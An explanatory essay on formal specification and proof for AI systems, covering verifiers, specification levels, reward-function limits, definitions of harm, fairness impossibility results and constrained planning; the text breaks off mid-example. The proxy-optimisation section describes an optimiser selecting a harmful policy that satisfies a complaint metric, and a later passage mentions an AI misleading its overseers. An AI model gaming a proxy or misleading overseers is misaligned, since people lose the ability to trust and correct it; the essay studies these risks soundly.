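# Formal specification and proof for advanced AI systems: what can be achieved and what cannot

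## What does it mean to prove something about an AI system?

Formal verification means proving, with every step checkable by machine, that a system meets a mathematical statement of what it must or must not do, for every input the statement covers. Computer scientists developed it to rule out errors in hardware and software, and research groups have applied it to an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and cryptographic software. The attempt to extend it to systems that learn from data is called "Verified AI". Testing, the usual alternative, can find unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none remains. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated for several months before users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

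A formal guarantee needs a mathematical description of the system and a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. For a program, the description is the program text and an exact account of what each instruction does. For a neural network, it is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. A verifier is a program or procedure that tries to show that the system meets the specification. When the attempt fails, many verifiers return a counterexample, an input on which the system violates the specification. When it succeeds, some return a proof, which a proof checker then accepts or rejects. A proof checker is a small program, such as the kernel of the proof languages Lean or Rocq.

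Finding a proof is far harder than checking one. Dalrymple and colleagues say a checker takes a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect it closely and need not trust whatever produced the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof-writing one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects any nonsense a model produces.

### One small program

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. For decades, the standard way to compute the midpoint of two positions, `low` and `high`, was `mid = (low + high) / 2`. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) explained that this line fails if `low + high` exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest value that a common type of machine integer can hold. The sum then wraps round to a negative number, and the program looks for a list entry at a negative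 position. The bug remained for about nine years in Java's standard library, in code Bloch had written, and for two decades in a textbook program that its author, Jon Bentley, had tested and proved correct.

This line can be specified in one sentence: for all 32-bit integers with 0 ≤ `low` ≤ `high`, `mid` equals their average, rounded down. About 2.3 quintillion pairs satisfy the condition, so a machine that tested a billion a second would need some 73 years to try them all. But a handful of pairs drawn at random would have exposed the bug, because roughly half of all the pairs overflow. Programmers missed it because they tested lists of ordinary length, and it appears only with about a billion entries, which nobody in the 1980s expected to see.

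SBV, a library that hands statements about programs to an automatic solver, finds the bug without such luck. For the old line, it returns a counterexample in which both positions are 2,147,483,647 and the computed midpoint is −1. For a corrected version, it returns "Q.E.D." One correction that Bloch suggests is `low + (high - low) / 2`, and its proof is short. Since 0 ≤ `low` ≤ `high`, the difference lies between 0 and the largest machine integer, so it cannot overflow. Adding half of it to `low` gives a number between `low` and `high`, so that cannot overflow either. Adding the whole number `low` before or after rounding down gives the same result, so the answer is the average, rounded down. The proof covers every such pair of positions, including those in lists that nobody has built yet.

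Bentley's proof went wrong because he treated the sum as ordinary arithmetic, in which numbers have no upper limit. His reasoning was correct only for a machine that does not exist, but a proof checker using the same description of integers would have accepted it. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what people take it to mean: the checker, the definitions, and the models of hardware and environment.

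A recent case shows where that boundary lies. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a data-compression program, along with a machine-checked proof that decompressing a compressed file of under a gigabyte restores the original. An April 2026 blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes 105 million runs on deliberately malformed inputs. The runs exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the underlying software layer that every such proof assumes is correct, and a crash in a part of lean-zip for which the agents had proved nothing. They exposed no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

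### When the answer is "unknown"

A verifier may return true, false or unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every statement it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true statement of the kind it handles. Many useful verifiers are sound but not complete.

A tiny network shows why. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives one that computes the larger of two numbers. It relies on a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, and its output is

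ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The output then never exceeds 1. A simple verifier that tracks only the range of each term finds that ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂) each lie between 0 and 1 and that ReLU(−x₂) is 0, so it bounds the output between 0 and 2. This bound is correct and certifies "never above 2", but it cannot certify "never above 1". The first two terms cannot both reach 1 because they share the same x₂, but separate ranges do not record this. The verifier therefore returns "unknown" for a true statement. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, describes the same outcome for this whole family of methods, whose bounds enclose the true values but may be too loose to settle the question.

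An answer of "unknown" means that the verifier could not decide whether the property holds, and it is not evidence of a fault in the network. The Rust compiler likewise rejects some correct programs because, as the Rust Book explains, accepting even one incorrect program would destroy trust in its guarantees, while rejecting a correct one only inconveniences the programmer. Completeness alone is easy to achieve. Szász and colleagues point out that a plain search for counterexamples that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, provided the search runs on the network as deployed. Testing is a search of this kind, so it is complete but not sound.

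### Four things a proof can be about

"A proof that an AI system is safe" could mean a theorem about the trained weights, the ordinary software around them, a single output, or the whole system operating in its environment.

Once training ends, a neural network's weights are fixed, so the network is a fixed function that we can prove theorems about. A typical theorem is that the network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given image. Another standard target for proof is ACAS Xu, a family of networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. It is still unclear how large a network such proofs can handle, and whether the statements we can prove are the ones that matter.

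Conventional code around the weights loads the model, passes on its messages, holds passwords and controls which tools the model may use. The older methods apply directly to this code. A proof could establish that no output of the model, however hostile, makes the code open a file outside a given folder, and it would need no facts about the weights. The remaining doubt is about the trusted base, which is the set of assumptions that can still be false after the checker has accepted the proof.

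A proof can also accompany a single output. The model proposes a program or a plan together with a proof that it meets a stated condition, and the receiver checks the proof before using it. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system that produced the output. The difficulty then becomes identifying the tasks for which anyone can state the condition that makes an output safe to use.

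A theorem about the whole system concerns outcomes, such as a car not hitting a pedestrian or advice not injuring a patient. It needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs. The hardest of these questions is whether people can describe the physical and social world accurately enough for such a theorem to be good evidence about real outcomes. A proof about the network's weights does not answer it. For example, a network may provably give the same label to every slightly altered photograph of a road sign even if that label is wrong.

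### How strong the guarantee is

A worst-case guarantee, such as the midpoint proof, holds for every input in a set. A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of failure when inputs follow an assumed distribution. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held for the US National Science Foundation, judges probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems, but warns that they may miss rare events and may not hold when real inputs drift from the assumed distribution. Even a bound of one failure per million actions allows about a thousand failures in a billion actions. The bound also doesn't protect against an attacker, who chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random.

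An asymptotic guarantee is weaker still: an estimate will approach the truth as computation grows, but its error may not be quantified when someone has to decide. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a sound bound with a proof concise enough for people to read and check). Methods that only converge in the limit are at levels 6 and 7. Dalrymple and colleagues set the threshold for a strong guarantee at level 8, where a formula gives how much of the system's possible behaviour a finite run has left uncovered.

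Test results can also support numerical bounds, but weaker ones than they seem to. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. But if failures were independent and the true rate were exactly one per million miles, the car would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, the same record supports an upper bound of only about three failures per million miles. The conditions may also change. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

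Specifications also differ in what they require over time. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as an agent sending a customer's records outside the company. A run that violates it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the agent answering every request. However a run has begun, some continuation satisfies the property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For binary search, correctness means never returning a wrong position (safety) and eventually returning (liveness).

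The two call for different proofs. For safety, the prover finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For liveness, the prover finds a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. They also differ for anyone watching a system run, since no finite record can show a breach of a liveness property. In practice people have deadlines in mind, as the essay *safety and liveness* observes, and a deadline turns "eventually answers" into "never goes ten seconds without answering", which is a safety property. Both kinds are necessary. A machine that is switched off meets a great many safety properties. (Writers on AI mostly use "safety" in a broader sense, for whatever matters most in a system's behaviour, and Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that they do so.)

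### What proofs used to cost, and what changes with learning

An operating system's kernel runs with full privileges, so a single bug in it can do any amount of damage. seL4 is a minimal kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The paper *seL4*, first published in 2009, describes how the kernel's developers proved that the C code always follows an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. The first stage of the proof connects the abstract specification to a detailed one that a computer can execute, and the second connects the detailed specification to the C code. At each stage, they showed that every step the more detailed version can take matches a step the more abstract version allows. The proof holds however the programs running on the kernel behave, even if they are malicious. The second stage uncovered 160 bugs, only 16 of which had also come up in testing,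 early use and automated code analysis.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 30 person-months. The 200,000-line proof took about 20 person-years, 11 on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries. (Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, also gives a figure of about 25 person-years, which includes design and implementation.) Kleppmann calculates that each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of proof work. One change that touched less than 5% of the code required about a person-year of new proof. Even so, the developers wrote that their result was "not an absolute guarantee", because it assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code are correct.

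AI agents that write proofs, as they did for lean-zip, can directly reduce that effort. But people also built seL4 to be proved, and AI agents don't change that. The developers found no deep errors in the C code, which they attributed to programmers having written it to a very precise specification. They also changed designs that made the proof awkward.

Nobody writes a neural network to a specification. A training procedure adjusts its weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and often those examples are the only statement of what the network is meant to do. The trained network still follows exact instructions, as Bollig remarks, so it is possible in principle to prove things about it. But it has no lines of code whose purpose a programmer could explain. Bollig compares the network that computes the larger of two numbers with another of identical shape, which has weights such as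 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. The second network returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. These results suggest that it also computes the larger number, at least approximately, but working through its weights for the inputs 0 and −10 gives about 10.06, when the larger number is 0.

That counts as an error only if the network was supposed to find the maximum, a requirement that fits on one line. For a network that sorts photographs of animals, the corresponding requirement would have to define when a picture shows a dog or a cat. Bollig comments that if we could write that down, we probably would not need the network.

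## Can the behaviour we want be written down exactly?

Nobody can define exactly when a photograph shows a dog, but engineers can still specify how a machine containing an image classifier should behave. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose designers can define safety for the whole car even if they cannot define correctness for its object detector. They can require that the car not hit anything without describing what a cyclist looks like. How hard a specification is to write depends largely on how much of the world it has to describe.

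"No memory error" is one of the easier requirements to write down exactly, because it refers only to the machine. A program meets this requirement if every address it reads or writes lies inside a block of memory that it has reserved and not yet released.

"No collision" is about the physical world, but it can still be stated briefly as "the car never occupies the same space as any other object". A verifier can't use this without a world model of how the car brakes and how other road users may move. It is also too strict, since no car can guarantee that another driver won't run into it. A usable version covers only collisions that the car causes or could have avoided, and it has to define "causes" and "could have avoided".

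"Lawful driving" is a long list of rules of different kinds. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", in which each rule has a rank and takes whatever mathematical form suits it, such as a cost function, a bound on a probability or a logical formula. A speed limit can be written as a single inequality, but a duty to drive with reasonable care cannot be formalised until someone decides what is reasonable.

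A world model for "no harmful advice" would have to include the user's health, money and family, and what the user does next. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a weaker requirement, that a chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. There is some progress on this. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that an AI's observed behaviour can be used to infer a range for how much harm it expects its own decisions to cause, though this presupposes a definition of harm. Nobody has a candidate specification for "everything people want".

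### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each approach would give if it succeeded.

| Level | The specification | What changes from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | |
| 1 | A pool of people judges the system's safety | A standard exists, but only in the judges' minds |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Anyone can read the standard, but an AI decides what it means in each case |
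| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of limited properties | The meaning is exact, so proof becomes possible, but for far fewer requirements |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks define some of the terms | The formula can mention things like "pedestrian", but nobody can read the definition |
| 5 | A formal statement that AI assembles from parts, all of which people audit | People can read every term |
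| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive safety properties | Coverage extends from parts of safety to safety in general |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | Coverage extends beyond safety |

The requirements about memory and collisions are at level 3, where specifications are often routine to write. Engineers already write them for drones that must stay inside a safe region and for medical device software.

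Moving to level 4 extends coverage, but the protection a proof offers can then depend on a network's labels being correct. For example, a proof might establish that a car never hits anything its network labels as a pedestrian. If the network fails to label a person crouching behind a pushchair, the theorem still holds but doesn't protect that person.

### Logic and rewards

The choice of formal language also limits what a specification can express. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Suppose that once someone presses stop, an AI agent must not act until a person restarts it:

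G (stop → (¬act W restart))

G means "at every step from now on", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". W, or "weak until", means that the condition on its left holds until the one on its right occurs, or forever if the right one never occurs. Writing the formula exposes choices that are easy to miss in the English sentence. For example, if stop and restart arrive at the same step, the formula permits the agent to act. The formula also fixes how its terms relate without defining them, so people still have to decide whether "act" covers a program that the agent launched before the stop and that is still running.

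This formula belongs to linear temporal logic, which describes what happens during a run. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Linear temporal logic cannot express this because the instruction concerns what could happen. A branching logic called CTL can express it as AG EF start, which means that from every point of every possible run, some continuation leads back to the start. Such requirements matter for agents that might do something irreversible.

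Machine-learning researchers more often describe a task with a reward function. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less. A Markov reward function assigns a number to the current state and action, regardless of how the agent got there. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be described by any such function.

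In a version of one of their examples, an agent moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a red button and a green button, and must press a different colour in each room. Two policies are acceptable (red then green, green then red) and two are not (red in both, green in both). The combined reward of the two acceptable policies includes each room's reward for red once and each room's reward for green once. The combined reward of the two unacceptable policies is the sum of the same terms, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones.

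Temporal logic can express the task in one line, G (red ↔ X green), where X means "at the next step". A reward function could also express it if the state included the last button pressed, because the designer could then reward each change of colour. The limit therefore depends on what the state records. Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting there were some tasks that no reward function could express. Their efficient algorithm finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment.

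Skalse and Abate set a stricter test. A reward function must rank all policies correctly, including mediocre ones, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best. (If it only has to make one given policy optimal, a reward function always exists, provided the policy is deterministic and ignores history.) They show that three kinds of task mostly fail the stricter test:

- **Several goals at once.** A single reward function can only represent a weighted sum of the goals. It cannot express "be as useful as possible, provided that safety reaches this threshold", except in degenerate cases such as when every policy reaches the threshold. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in usefulness makes up for any loss of safety.
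- **Caution.** Someone may prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate prove, for the discount rates that people use in practice, that a new reward function can preserve the original ranking of all conceivable runs only by rescaling and shifting their totals. That leaves the agent as willing to gamble as before.
- **Keeping options open.** For "always be able to return", a reward function exists in each particular environment, but someone has to work out every state from which return is possible, and the answer is different in the next environment.

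These limits apply to reward functions, not to mathematics in general. Skalse and Abate point to learning algorithms that handle many such tasks by other means, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to use probabilities, counterfactuals and comparisons between runs. But the results undermine the idea of treating a proof that a system maximises its reward as proof that it behaves as people want.

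### Defining "never cause harm"

In temporal logic, "never cause harm" can be written as G ¬harm, so the whole difficulty is in defining harm. Under a common counterfactual definition, a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows how this definition goes wrong and proposes a replacement.

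In one of their cases, a military drone bombs a camp to protect refugees from a rebel attack, but the camp turns out to be the refugees' own. The rebels would have killed all the refugees anyway if the drone had done nothing, so under the counterfactual definition the bomb did no harm.

Their definition needs a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. It also needs a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility, which represents what the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

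1. The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
2. There is an alternative such that taking the action, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

To test for causation, replace the action with the alternative while holding any chosen set of other variables at the values they actually had. If the outcome changes, the action was a cause. For the drone, the equations are:

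- killed by bomb = bomb
- killed by rebels = attack and not killed by bomb
- dead = killed by bomb or killed by rebels

If we remove only the bomb, the refugees still die, because the variable "killed by rebels" becomes true. In reality, the rebels killed no one. If we hold that variable at "false" and remove the bomb, the refugees survive. If the default is survival, then the drone harmed them, which is what most people would say.

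The default separates harm from a mere failure to help. If a man considers giving a friend some golf clubs but keeps them, the friend would have been better off with the gift but is not harmed, because he had no reason to expect it. The default can also vary by place. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in much of Europe, even though the causal structure is the same.

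Another case remains in dispute because the verdict depends on which options the model includes. A self-driving car detects that it will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. It is designed to give a driver 10 seconds to take over, so it does not alert Bob, the driver, and steers into the safety fence, which injures him. The outcomes are scored 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the fence and 0 for the collision. The manufacturer's model contains two options, steering into the fence or doing nothing. Under the definition, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob argues that the car could also have alerted him, and that he would then have swerved round the obstacle. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him.

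Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle this. They think their definition is useful because it shows precisely where Bob and the manufacturer disagree. But a verifier would need to settle the disagreement, because "This car never strictly harms its driver" could be a theorem in the manufacturer's model and false in Bob's, and no amount of proof search would show which model to use.

Experts also disagree about how to define harm. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson compare the outcome with what a default action would have produced, instead of with a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that, under this definition, a doctor who follows the guidelines does no harm even if the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug, because following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition leaves so much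 freedom in choosing what to hold constant that it classifies harmless actions as harmful. This dispute concerns harm to one person. When an action puts many people at risk, Beckers and colleagues argue that adding up each person's expected harm is not always right.

AI may help people write better specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to propose candidate specifications, criticise them and find cases where two of them differ, although formal statements written by AI can contain errors too. An AI could well have discovered Bob's case before any crash, but someone would still have had to decide whether the car should give the driver a chance that its designers thought he couldn't use.

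### What a strong optimiser does to a proxy

When people cannot define harm, they often measure something that goes along with it. Suppose that a company counts complaints about its advice chatbot, and that in ordinary use one harmed person in ten complains. These are the results per 10,000 answers for four ways of giving advice:

| Policy | People harmed | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 10 |
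| Average | 200 | 20 |
| Careless | 400 | 40 |
| Harm that appears years later | 500 | 5 |

Among the first three policies, complaints track harm perfectly. The last policy does the most harm but draws the fewest complaints, because only one victim in a hundred connects the harm with the advice. If the specification is "at most 8 complaints per 10,000 answers", only the most harmful policy meets it, and a proof that it does would be correct.

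The stronger the search, the more likely this is to happen. If one possible policy in a million has such delayed effects, a developer who tries ten policies has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one. An optimiser that tries ten million has a better than 99.99% chance, and it will keep what it finds because nothing else scores as well. This can happen without the optimiser intending any harm. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system it governs is good at planning or optimising.

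They also require that a system be able to satisfy a specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. With a limit of 15 complaints, the cautious policy passes, and a search that stops at the first passing policy will probably find one like it. The limit reduces the pressure to exploit the measure but doesn't fix the measure, because the policy with delayed effects also passes.

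Learning the specification from human behaviour does not avoid the difficulty. Many different reward functions usually fit the data, even when the data are unlimited, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, and people generally cannot read the learned function. Skalse and Abate add that most of these methods assume that a Markov reward function can represent people's preferences.

### What developers write instead

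The companies that build the most capable models describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version in October 2026, which has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. Unlike the formal definition of harm, this description contains no default utility or list of options, so the model has to supply them case by case.

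OpenAI deliberately leaves some decisions to the model's judgement. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which predates the October version, describes a small set of hard rules that no user can override, a larger set of defaults that users can change, and lists of considerations for grey areas. For side effects, the model must balance finishing the task against considerations such as avoiding irreversible actions and keeping actions in proportion to the goal. OpenAI argues that greater intelligence does not settle which trade-offs between values to make, and that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters. Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, and warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

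Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on the dilemma behind this approach. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. Mowshowitz likes the new discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance in hard cases.

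He also finds a gap in the wording of one rule, which tells the model to treat the *side* effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a simulation. He points out that the direct effects must count too. A sensible reader assumes this without noticing the omission, but under a formal specification with the same gap, a system could ignore the direct effects of its actions and still provably comply.

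Such documents are at level 2 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues. They can cover almost any situation, and developers can test models against them, but they contain nothing that a verifier could prove.

### Are narrow specifications enough?

Preventing some of the worst dangers may not require a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues list systems that engineers could specify exactly in the near term: computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places, expire after a set time or have a remote off switch. They present these as early gains, but the examples could also support a larger argument. An engineered pandemic requires physical DNA, and a runaway AI requires chips. If exact rules govern the synthesisers and the chips, it matters less that nobody can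 formalise what the AI intends.

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. This is a stronger objection to levels 6 and 7 than to narrow rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. Young proposes physically enforced limits that hold whatever the software does, and the argument for these is similar to the argument for narrow specifications.

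The DNA synthesiser shows the limits of the narrow approach. A rule against a fixed list of pathogens is exact, but someone could design a dangerous sequence that is not on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a broader rule, to reject any sequence that could help to produce a pathogen or a toxin. That rule needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, so it is no longer narrow. A third rule, to make only sequences on an approved list, is exact, and it is safe if every entry is harmless, but it would block most new research.

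Exact rules can stop a danger that has to pass through a known physical or digital bottleneck, provided that such rules cover every route and people accept the drawbacks. Other dangers have no bottleneck. An AI can manipulate an official, mislead its overseers or give subtly bad medical advice in ordinary sentences, and no list of forbidden sentences separates these from honest ones. The available standards for these dangers are human judgment and documents like the Model Spec.

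## How many requirements can one design satisfy at once?

There is no fixed limit on how many requirements one design can satisfy. A program that opens no files satisfies a million requirements that each forbid it to open a different file. But if a user asks a program to delete a file, it cannot satisfy both a requirement to carry out every request and a requirement never to delete a file.

Requirements are jointly satisfiable if at least one possible design meets them all. Such a design may still be impractical to find, and whoever finds it may be unable to prove that it meets every requirement. Faster computers and better proof search help with both problems. If the requirements contradict each other, proof search can at most prove that they do.

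### Requirements that contradict each other

Contradictions become more likely as requirements accumulate. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, drew random sets from 36 kinds of writing constraint, such as a banned letter, a required word or an exact number of paragraphs. A program that checked for incompatible constraints rejected about 32% of the sets of four and about 98% of the sets of twelve. Four constraints form 6 pairs and twelve form 66, so a 6% chance of conflict in each pair would be enough to produce both figures.

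Some contradictions are much harder to notice than a banned letter in a required word. Suppose a court uses a tool that labels defendants high-risk or low-risk, and consider four numbers for any group of defendants:

- the base rate p, the share of the group who reoffend
- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk
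- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high-risk

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that these numbers always satisfy

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

To see why, take a group of n people. The tool correctly labels pn(1 − FNR) of them as high-risk, and for each of these it wrongly labels (1 − PPV)/PPV others as high-risk. Multiplying these two numbers gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)n people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

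It seems fair to require that all three performance figures be the same for every group. But suppose the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups with different base rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

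A non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as one in group B. The designer could lower group A's false positive rate to 0.05 and keep the positive predictive value at 0.8, but the tool would then miss 80% of group A's reoffenders.

This conflict led to a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equally reliable labels had to have unequal error rates.

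Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities instead of labels. They require that the probabilities be accurate within each group, that reoffenders have the same average score x in both groups, and that non-reoffenders have the same average score y in both. If the probabilities are accurate, a group's average score equals its base rate:

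px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x).

With two different base rates, this can hold in both groups only if x = 1 and y = 0, meaning the tool predicts perfectly. So the three requirements are compatible only with perfect prediction or equal base rates, whether a tool or a human judge makes the predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

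The designer has to drop a requirement or loosen it substantially, and which one to drop depends on how the court uses the tool. Chouldechova analyses cases in which a high-risk label leads to a harsher penalty, and notes that some tools are instead used to direct people to support.

Similar theorems apply to specifications that rank whole outcomes from best to worst. The most famous is Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can turn individual rankings into a collective ranking and meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets it aside because it assumes, among other things, that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences, and an AI system need not be limited in this way. He relies instead on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations. One of them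 uses a chain of comparisons, here with illustrative numbers:

1. Start with a million people who all have a welfare of 100.
2. Raise them all to 101 and add a huge crowd at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. This seems no worse, since the original people gain and the new lives are worth living.
3. Share welfare equally so that everyone is at 2. If the crowd is large enough, this seems at least as good, because it removes the inequality and nearly everyone gains.
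4. Raise everyone to 3, which is clearly better.

The last population must therefore be better than the first. But many people also believe that some very happy population is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. No complete ranking can satisfy all four judgments.

Eckersley's preferred solution is to let the system be uncertain. It could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, though he proves that at least two comparisons in the cycle must then stay undecided, because if only one were, the others would settle it. It could also assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the n judgments in the cycle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one judgment has at least a 1/n chance of being violated. For the chain above, that minimum is 25%.

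An uncertain system still has to act, so it needs another rule, such as asking a person. These theorems don't affect a specification like "never write outside this folder", because it doesn't rank outcomes. Eckersley argues that they matter for software that allocates scarce medical care, because it trades the length of some people's lives against the quality of others'.

### Finding a design that meets them all

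When requirements are compatible, how hard it is to find a design that meets them depends more on their form than on their number. Suppose an AI agent can handle requests by a fast method, which takes 1 minute and makes 4 errors per 1,000 requests, or a careful method, which takes 5 minutes and makes 1 error per 1,000. Its users want at most 2 errors per 1,000 requests and an average time of at most 4 minutes. Neither method meets both limits, but a mixture can. If the agent uses the fast method for a share x of requests, it makes 1 + 3x errors per 1,000 requests and takes 5 − 4x minutes on average, so any x from 1/4 to 1/3 meets both limits.

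If the users tighten the time limit to 3.5 minutes, no mixture meets both limits. For every x, four times the errors plus three times the minutes equals 4(1 + 3x) + 3(5 − 4x) = 19, but meeting both limits would require a total of at most 4 × 2 + 3 × 3.5 = 18.5.

This is a small linear program, in which every requirement is a linear inequality. A constrained Markov decision process extends this approach to agents whose actions change their situation. The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A set of equations keeps these frequencies consistent with where the agent starts and how its actions move it between states. Each limit on an average, such as expected harm, adds one inequality. This format can therefore express a safety threshold, which a single Markov reward function generally cannot.

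Algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, so a hundred extra limits are rarely a problem. When no solution exists, a weighted sum like the one above always proves it, and a proof checker can confirm the arithmetic. The difficulty is the number of states, because thirty yes-or-no facts about the world already give more than a billion.

Helly's theorem limits how many requirements it takes to produce a conflict. A requirement is convex if, whenever two designs satisfy it, every weighted average of them does too. If a design has d adjustable numbers and finitely many convex requirements conflict, then some d + 1 or fewer of them already conflict. For example, suppose an agent divides its time among three tasks and must give each at least 40%. The shares must total 100%, so the design has two adjustable numbers and d + 1 is three. Any two of the requirements are compatible, but all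 three together need 120% of the agent's time, so checking only pairs would miss the conflict.

The theorem is useful for designs with a few adjustable numbers, because engineers can trace any conflict to a handful of requirements and renegotiate those. It offers little help with a neural network that has a billion weights, because a minimal conflict could involve a billion and one requirements, and requirements on weights are usually not convex. Even a simple choice can break convexity. For example, a car may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes hits the obstacle.

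Requirements about sequences of events raise another difficulty, because other people's behaviour affects whether the system can meet them. Consider an agent that sends reports and has two requirements in temporal logic, where G again means "always" and F means "eventually":

- G (request → F send): the agent eventually sends a report after every request.
- G (send → approved): the agent sends only when a person approves.

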